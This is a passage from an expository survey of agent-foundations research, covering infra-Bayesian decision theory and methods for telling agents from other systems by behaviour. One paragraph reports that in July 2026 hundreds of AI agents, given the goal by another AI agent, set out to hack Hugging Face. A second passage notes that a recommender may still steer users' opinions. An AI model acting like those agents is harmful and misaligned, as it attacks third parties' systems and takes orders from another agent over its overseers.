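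Wei Dai also worried that a better theory of reasoning could help people build more capable AI before they know how to align it, and he gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. MIRI took this possibility seriously and decided in 2018 to keep its new research private by default. Secrecy may reduce the risk, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes or benefit from the deconfusion.

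This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that agent theory is irrelevant to real systems, since a theory that cannot be applied to machine learning will not speed it up. The worrying possibility is a theory that improves an AI's reasoning without helping anyone control its goals.

### What could settle the dispute

Researchers can test whether the theory applies to real systems. Dewey said that trying to use it on existing AI would be very informative and was the most likely way to raise his estimate. In the discussion under his essay, AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, was suggested as a starting point. The rules of Go determine the result of perfect play from any position, but AlphaGo cannot calculate that result, so it has to estimate a logical fact. A theory of logical uncertainty should ideally predict where those estimates go wrong. If it failed to,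 that would be evidence against the theory's usefulness for current systems, and weaker evidence against its usefulness for later ones.

Researchers can test machine learning safety methods only on the systems they have. Dewey expected some early failures to reveal any serious need for better theory, but he accepted that others might appear only in very capable systems, when it could be too late to respond.

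Soares believed that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first, but events have so far gone against that forecast. Deep learning has remained the main route to more capable systems, which supports MacDermott's doubts about building an aligned AI by hand. This weakens the case for precise specification more than the case for deconfusion or prediction.

Whether a precise theory of agency exists is harder to judge. Someone could prove the sceptics wrong by finding one, but years without success are only weak evidence that none exists. In the meantime, both sides rely on the history of science, and the answer depends heavily on which examples they choose. The theorists can cite Maxwell's equations and Turing's theory of computation, while their critics can cite much of biology and sociology. People are also more likely to forget elegant theories that led nowhere than ones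 that worked, so a fair comparison would have to count the failures too. It would still require a judgement about whether agency is more like computation or a living organism.

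## Agents whose hypotheses are all false: infra-Bayesianism, 2018 to 2026

Vanessa Kosoy is one of the people looking for the precise theory of agency that the critics doubt exists. When the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her, she was a research associate at MIRI and had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years. She set out a *learning-theoretic agenda* for alignment in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), where she says she is fairly optimistic that it leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution will arrive in time.

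Kosoy's agenda starts from what AIXI lacks. One of her complaints is that AIXI does best on average over all the universes in its prior, although any real agent lives in only one. She therefore wants regret bounds that hold in every environment of some class. She says an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. With a theory that has such bounds, researchers could work out, for example, whether an AI would have enough data to learn what people value within a practical time.

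Such bounds require restrictions on the environment. Suppose one of two doors leads to the best reward forever and the other to the worst, and the agent can't tell which is which. No policy has low regret in both cases, so learning theorists usually rule out such traps, although the real world has many of them. Passwords cause a milder problem. A 30-bit password takes only about 30 bits to describe, but guessing it takes about 500 million attempts on average, so an environment with a short description can still take very long to learn. Most of the work since 2020 has addressed another obstacle, the failure of realizability.

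### How a Bayesian learner goes wrong

Without realizability, a Bayesian agent loses the guarantee that its predictions will converge to the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that watches a coin and assumes it has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the agent uses Bayes's rule to assign a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss.

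If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which is wrong but does little harm. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After 31 tosses the agent has seen 21 heads and gives the next one a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails, which lowers the probability of heads to about 1/3, and then the next 64 are all heads. The probability keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and each mistaken spell lasts about twice as long as the one before.

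An agent smaller than its world normally has only false hypotheses, because it can only use hypotheses it has the computing power for. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents are certain the world is computationally simple, and that being certain of something false naturally gets them into trouble.

A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it could never calculate with. For example, a hidden function might take a network of points and return either the size of the largest group in which all points are linked or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the learner can find out which function it is by submitting a network of n points that are all linked, because the answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such examples are contrived, and that nobody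 could plausibly specify a learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

Some Bayesian predictors can still make good predictions when all their hypotheses are false. If every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the rest follow a pattern no program can produce, a version of Solomonoff's predictor still learns to predict the zeros. Nobody knows whether it would succeed if those bits were only usually 0. Learning theorists often rely instead on *agnostic* guarantees, which assume nothing about the world and compare the learner with the best of a given set of strategies. But *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that such guarantees are hard to get for anything more complicated than learning from labelled examples.

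### The umbrella

In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, whose hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The simplest such hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that includes all mixtures and limits of its members. The agent does not say how likely each member is. Economists call this kind of ignorance *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent judges each action by its expected reward under the least favourable member, then takes the action with the best result:

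choose a to maximize min(P in h(a)) E_P[r]

Here h(a) is the credal set that hypothesis h gives for action a, and r is the reward.

Suppose the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 0.6 whatever the weather. Going without one is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

| Action | Rain has a chance of 0.3 | Rain has a chance of 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
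| Go without | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 leaves it at home, because the expected payoff is 0.7 without it and 0.6 with it. If that belief is right, the Bayesian earns 0.1 more per day on average than the infra-Bayesian, but if the chance is really 0.6, it earns 0.2 less. A Bayesian who put the chance above 0.4 would also take the umbrella, so the two methods often agree.

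The credal set allows the chance of rain to change every day within its limits, even in response to the agent's past actions. To analyse this, Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution the hypothesis allows. Kosoy notes that the theory can therefore be recast as expected utility maximization in a game against Murphy.

Gelb gives an example where thinking about an adversary clearly helps. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and the player, chooses which question to ask. The player can either decline or answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. If the player, Bob, plans to say yes to both questions, he will be right about both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks a question he will get wrong,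 so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

Even if Bob knows all about Omega's methods, he will still play if he relies on a single probability distribution. Whichever question comes up, at least one of the two answers has a probability of at least 1/2 under that distribution, so betting on the likelier answer looks worth at least 5 cents to him. He would decline only if he believed that his answer affects the truth. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question. For any answers she plans to give, some distribution in her set makes her lose on average, so she declines.

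### Keeping to a plan

Beliefs of this kind are awkward to update, as Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

- In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other.
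- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. If it plans to say "tails" after heads as well, it expects 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. If it plans to say "heads" after heads, it expects 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.25. It should therefore plan to say "tails" every time, because that plan has the higher worst case.

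Now the coin lands heads. If the agent discards everything about tails, each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two answers look equally good and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. Kosoy and Appel have the agent keep a record of what the tails branch contributed, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. With these amounts added back, "tails" again has a worst case of 0.5 and "heads" a worst case of 0.25.

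In the full theory, each member of the set is therefore a pair (m, b). Here m is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1, and b is the value recorded from branches that did not happen. Under each pair, a plan with payoffs f is worth the sum of m(x)f(x) over all outcomes, plus b. Such a set is called an *infradistribution*. After an observation, the agent deletes the impossible outcomes from m, adds their expected payoff to b, and rescales the whole set. If the set has only one relevant pair, this update reduces to Bayes's rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical language. Unlike a Bayesian's beliefs, the updated beliefs depend on the agent's goal and on what it would have done if things had gone differently.

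### Predictors and Nirvana

Murphy also provides a way to handle Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with $1,000,000 if she expects the agent to take only that box. An ordinary environment responds to what the agent does, not to what it would do. Kosoy and Appel therefore use one environment for each possible prediction, and add a rule that sends the agent to "Nirvana", where it receives an enormous reward, if it doesn't act as predicted. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so he always picks the environment with the correct prediction. The agent then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both.

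The trick has two versions. The version that gives Nirvana an infinite reward covers any problem in which the environment responds to the agent's policy, but its mathematics is messy and the agent cannot randomize. The other gives Nirvana the highest ordinary reward forever, which makes the theory neater but covers fewer problems. Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies a later version to agents that meet such problems repeatedly. Its guarantee requires *pseudocausality*, which roughly means that what happens to the agent cannot depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

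### Regret against an adversary

Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what Murphy will do. If V* is the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = T · V* − E[total reward].

In the umbrella example V* is 0.6, so an agent that averages 0.6 per day has no regret, even if the weather was dry enough that the agent would have done better without an umbrella. Having no regret in this sense is easier than matching the best policy for the actual weather, and it is possible in worlds that the agent cannot fully describe.

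The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose it also considers a dry climate, where the chance of rain never exceeds 0.2 and going without an umbrella is worth at least 0.8. An agent that always carried an umbrella there would lose at least 0.2 per day, so it has to watch the weather.

In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied this kind of learning in *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. On each round, the learner chooses an "arm", Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Kosoy's algorithm extends a standard optimistic method, in which the learner assumes that the most favourable hypothesis it still considers possible is true and chooses the best arm under that hypothesis. It then either gets the reward it hoped for or gets evidence against the hypothesis. For a class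 that includes ordinary linear bandits, in which the average reward is a linear function of the arm's features, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants, total regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per round.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to tasks with several steps. One of their examples is a household robot that can describe how objects move with ordinary probabilities but can only put limits on how people will behave. They proved a regret bound for robust reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each:

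H · √(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of H² · ∛(SAT²).

Both bounds leave out constants and logarithms. The new bound grows more slowly with T but depends more heavily on the number of states. With 4 actions and 10-step episodes, it becomes the smaller of the two after about 40 episodes if there are 10 states, and after about 400 million if there are 100. For linear bandits, they also reduced the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm.

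### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems whose state doesn't change. They first gave it a single ordinary prior, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems.

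They then tested it on a bandit whose first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and whose second does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm could lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

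In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes could hold $1 and $10. The agent followed the best policy, taking one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate. It knew the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that it was.

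| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly mistaken prior. Compared with a Bayesian whose prior was accurate, it did no better in risky worlds and much worse in safe ones. The mistaken prior had to be very wrong for the first Bayesian to do so badly. The reported regrets imply that pulling a trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding a safe one adds 0.4. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave more reward would therefore avoid it if the chance of a trap was above about 4%. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret, measured against the best policy for the actual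 world, still grows in proportion to time.

### Computing cost

An agent meant for a world too complex to model needs an algorithm it can run. Kosoy and Pathak found the first class of these bandits, apart from those with a limited number of arms, that a learner can solve efficiently. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, where each ball can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the average outcome to the arm, with a further condition that prevents the solutions from only touching the edge of the outcome ball.

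Their simpler algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, picks the arm with the best worst case within that region, and enlarges the region if the result falls outside it. A block adds at most about √n to the regret if its result falls within the region. Otherwise it may add about n, but this can happen only about log n times. Leaving out logarithms, the total regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest, at about T^(2/3), when n is also about T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, then improved the bound to √T with a method that ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from on the order of 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do better than √T apart from logarithmic factors, and the improved algorithm runs in polynomial time.

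Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of possibilities, or if the arms form a general shape with flat faces. Even a learner that already knew the true hypothesis could not then find the best arm efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. Efficient methods for anything like the real world will therefore need hypotheses with much more structure, which Kosoy's agenda lists among its open problems.

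### Too much caution, and too few hypotheses

Preparing for the worst can make an agent waste good opportunities, as the safe worlds in the trap experiment show. In a more extreme case, an agent with Knightian uncertainty about whether a meteor is about to hit might spend all its time saying goodbye. The theory lets a designer give the meteor strike an ordinary probability instead, but someone must then decide which uncertainties to average over and which to handle by assuming the worst.

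Appel and Kosoy have a better answer for agents that learn. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the chance of rain is at most 0.6 under one hypothesis and at most 0.2 under another. If the actual chance is always 0.1, both are true. The second guarantees a reward of 0.8 per day, so the agent must eventually leave its umbrella at home. This works only if the second hypothesis is among those the agent starts with.

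*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) examines what happens when none of an agent's hypotheses fits what it observes. In its example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns and expects everything else to be as bad as possible. The rain stops, which the agent explains as Murphy's attempt to lure it to the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would gain nothing from this trick, and none of the agent's hypotheses can explain what it sees. In such a case its regret bound doesn't rule out any action, including touching the stove.

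A partial description can be enough to prevent this. Suppose something bad happens on every turn whose number is not divisible by any square larger than 1, which is about 61% of turns. The agent's only hypothesis may be that nothing bad happens on turns divisible by 4 or 9. Murphy could then cause trouble on 67% of turns, but he might choose the 61% pattern if it tricked the agent into a harmful mistake every time. An agent with low regret must therefore behave sensibly when it sees the pattern. An ordinary learner whose hypotheses all describe complete worlds with finitely many states has no such protection.

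The same essay concludes that infra-Bayesian guarantees are still weak but improve on the classical ones. Nobody has described a set of hypotheses that is small enough to use and detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen to an agent. Adding the hypothesis that "everything else costs at most a certain amount on average" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would need to know what period to average over. Infra-Bayesianism also has no general answer to traps.

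### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy has also used the theory to address what she calls *Cartesian privilege*. AIXI measures how simple a hypothesis is by how easily a program can generate the agent's own observations. Physicists, by contrast, look for simple equations about particles and fields, which would become far more complicated if they had to describe the colours reaching one person's retina. In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, hypotheses describe the universe as a whole, including which computations take place in it, and the agent has to work out its own place in that universe. Kosoy's proposed alignment method, *Physicalist Superimitation*, is based on this and is meant to let an AI learn its user's values and act on them.

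The theory implies the disturbing *monotonicity principle*, under which the agent behaves as if no event had negative value. For example, it would create a person who will suffer terribly if doing so gave a child an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it assumes that countless copies of this suffering already exist somewhere. In this theory an exact copy of an experience adds nothing, so the agent sees no harm in creating one more, and it counts the child's enjoyment as a gain because that would be new.

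Kosoy agrees that this is a serious problem, but replies that it follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows any computation at all to be running somewhere. She made that assumption because it gives the theory useful mathematical properties. She suspects those properties matter for learning but has not shown that they are necessary. Every solution she knew of required accepting some other strange philosophical claim, and she does not propose building an AI on these assumptions as they stand.

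## Telling agents from other systems by their behaviour, 2018 to 2026

An agent in infra-Bayesian physicalism would have to work out which part of the universe it is. An engineer looking at an unfamiliar AI system has a similar problem from the outside, such as finding out whether a trained network is an agent or which of several connected programs is making the decisions. Expected utility theory, AIXI and infra-Bayesianism don't help with this, because they all start with an agent that has already been identified, along with its actions and goal.

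The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to settle such questions by looking at how people predict things. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone taking the *design stance* relies on what the system's makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it this way helps people predict it.

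Levine thinks this stance is becoming more useful for AI. If an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person in charge of it asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent had given them the goal. Saying that they were trying to break in explains their behaviour far better than a list of network weights would.

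### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They start from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the reading is too low" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

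The calculation compares two families of explanations. A *device* explanation is a rule that produces the next action directly from what the system has seen and done. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each family starts with a probability of one half. Let D be the probability that the device explanations, averaged by their weights, gave to the actions the system took, and let A be the same figure for the agent explanations. By Bayes's rule,

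P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

Orseau and his colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react to the last move and the kind of square ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are −ln D and −ln A, so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means that the explanation made the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other explanation did.

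| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the probability that it is an agent is about 0.999. It still counts as an agent when it takes a poor route, because it would be very unlikely to reach that balloon by accident. The triangle that appears to change its mind counts as an agent only if the agent explanations allow for a change of goal. Otherwise their score is 92.1, and the device explanations score better.

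The method gives a probability of 0.92 that the random triangle is a device, but this means very little, because guessing each move by rolling a fair four-sided die would score 138.6, better than either family. The method only compares two explanations, so it can favour one even when both are bad.

The classification also depends on which explanations each family contains. An observer might say that the wall-following triangle wants to stay near walls, but the agent family included only balloons as goals. The opposite problem arises if the device family includes every program, as in Solomonoff's predictor. Some of those programs plan towards goals, so any agent can also be described as a device, using a program that is longer by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by giving slow programs less weight.

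### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues pointed out two further weaknesses. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is so easy to describe that mentioning a goal cannot shorten the description. The method also considers only what the system actually does, not what it would do if circumstances changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas someone who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger one.

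They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a hungry mouse goes right. It would learn to go left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice became so slippery that it usually carried the mouse the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would not change direction in either case, so it does not meet the definition.

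To find agents in a larger system, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram and give each variable a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's position has the slipperiness of the ice as its mechanism, and the mouse's move has the mouse's decision rule. A change to a mechanism lasts for many trials, so the mouse has time to adapt. The algorithm then has three steps:

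1. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable or mechanism, and see whether another one responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Cut W off from everything it affects, and check that V's mechanism still responds. Then cut V off from everything it affects, and check that V's mechanism no longer responds. An arrow that passes both checks is *terminal*.
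3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W something that an agent values for its own sake. Decisions and values joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese tends to be. But if the mouse had the same chance of cheese wherever it ended up, it would stop adapting to the ice. The arrow from the ice is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means to an end. The arrow from the cheese passes both checks, so the algorithm labels the move a decision and the cheese a goal.

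Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to impose any rule on any variable. Real systems will meet these conditions only roughly, and under weaker ones the algorithm can mislabel other variables as decisions. Another assumption, that only decisions adapt in the way step 2 tests for, is close to the definition itself. So the theorem shows that the algorithm applies the definition correctly, but it can't show that the definition is a good one.

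The thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it behaves the same way when the electrician connects an air conditioner. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently for an air conditioner. Likewise, the process that trains a game-playing program is an agent, but the finished program usually isn't. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights don't change after training, but a model told in its prompt that the heater is now an air conditioner may well change its plan, as a person would.

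The definition can also correct a safety analysis. In 2021 Tom Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and several co-authors proposed a content recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's real clicks. They intended this to remove the recommender's incentive to change people's opinions. But engineers often build such a model from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. The algorithm detects this causal chain, which means the recommender may still be steering opinions.

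### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The algorithm returns only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to Dennett's emphasis on prediction to measure goal-directedness by degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a utility function U than by assuming it chooses at random.

This requires a prediction for agents of every level of skill. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, they use the most random one, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. For a single choice, it gives action a in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | a, s]). If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With n possible actions, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π is

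MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where π_β is the predicted policy. For a series of choices, one adds up the terms.

Suppose another mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always failing is no more likely to happen by chance than always succeeding.

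Multiplying the utility function by a constant leaves the score the same, and a system that cannot affect its supposed goal always scores zero. Bigger tasks allow higher scores, up to 6.9 for ten choices like the mouse's. The score therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal rather than how strongly a system wants something.

If nobody knows the goal, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent walks to a target while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. Both scores fell as the researchers made more of the agent's moves random, from 10% to 90%. They then enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for the real reward fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent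 was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always walked to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described that better. The narrower goal fits what the agent did, but it could mislead someone predicting what the agent would do if those squares were blocked.

They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to wait for a long plan to finish before finding evidence of it.

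The method's main weakness is that the evaluator has to choose what the utility function may depend on. If the function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, for the same reason that Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If the evaluator leaves out what the system is optimizing for, the score will be too low. The method also requires running other policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical in the real world.

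### Goals as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, is a rival account of agents. As Levine explains it, the agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations rather than a separate utility function. The distribution gives the probability each observation would have if things went as the agent wants. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising, so it looks for warmth.

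Surprise has an exact meaning here. An observation with probability P has a surprise of −log P. When the agent updates its beliefs, it chooses from a limited family of distributions the q with the lowest *variational free energy*:

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact Bayesian belief) − log P(x).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from what Bayes's rule would give. The second is the agent's surprise at the observation x. Bayes's rule requires adding up the probabilities of all the hidden states, but the agent can calculate F without doing so, so the theory suits agents with limited computing power.

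To choose a policy, the agent minimizes its *expected free energy*:

G(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ).

The first sum measures how surprising the agent expects its observations to be, judged by its goal. In the second, I is the mutual information between the hidden state and the next observation, which measures how much the agent expects to learn.

Suppose the controller that doesn't know whether it has a heater or an air conditioner has a g that gives a rise in temperature a probability of 0.8 and a fall 0.2. If it switches its output on, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the expected surprise is 0.92. The reading would also provide information about the wiring, which reduces G by 0.27, to 0.65. Suppose that with the output off, a rise and a fall are again equally likely but the reading provides no information about the wiring. G is then 0.92, so the controller switches the output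 on. It would leave the output off only if that gave at least a 70% chance of a rise.

A utility maximizer would also run the test if it could use the answer later. The active predictor would run it even with no decisions left to make, because it values information for its own sake. Levine describes valuing information this way as a less demanding substitute for planning ahead.

Apart from the information term, the two theories are close. If the utility of a course of events is Σ log g(xₜ), minimizing the first sum is the same as maximizing expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility function on observations is the logarithm of some g, up to a constant. For example, the controller's g makes a rise worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than a fall. But this kind of goal concerns only observations, so holding a match under the controller's thermometer would meet it as well as a real rise in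 temperature would.

The best-known objection is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room where it could predict everything, and stay there. Animals don't do this. The usual reply is that the agent judges its future by its goal, not its forecasts. Going without food is surprising in this sense to a hungry animal, even if it is completely predictable. The room also gains nothing from the information term, because the agent can't learn anything there. This answers the objection, but only by using g as a utility function. The theory then explains no more than expected utility does about where an agent's goals come from.

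Some supporters of active inference also use it to define an agent. They look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once the blanket's state is known, neither side carries any further information about the other. Under this definition, an agent is something that keeps such a boundary intact by sensing and responding to its surroundings. But bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment might lose all their sensors over many generations and still keep themselves intact.

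### Agency relative to a frame

Each of these methods requires somebody to make a choice before it gives an answer, whether about the list of possible goals, the variables in a diagram or the edge of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can avoid such choices, which together they call a *reference frame*. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology and argue that each depends on the frame:

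- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program, one can likewise treat the first layers of the network as part of the environment, and this can change what the optimal policy is.
- An agent is the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves but isn't the source of the movement. Causal experiments can identify sources, but the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes.
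- An agent has a goal. A utility function that gives everything a value of zero fits all behaviour, and even a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from these.
- An agent adapts. A policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive, but it is also a fixed rule that never changes.

*Discovering Agents* illustrates the second point with a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. A detailed diagram contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser diagram of the same system contains only one. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate.

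If Abel and colleagues are right, any workable definition of agency depends on an observer's choices, and "is this language model an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies a frame. Their argument is so far philosophical, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame. It also leaves open how much the choice of frame matters in practice. Speed depends on a frame too, but physicists can convert one observer's measurements into another's. The choice may also not affect clear cases, if a person passes all four tests in every reasonable frame and a stone always fails. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain a system, which is also Dennett's criterion.

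### Do language models have consistent preferences?

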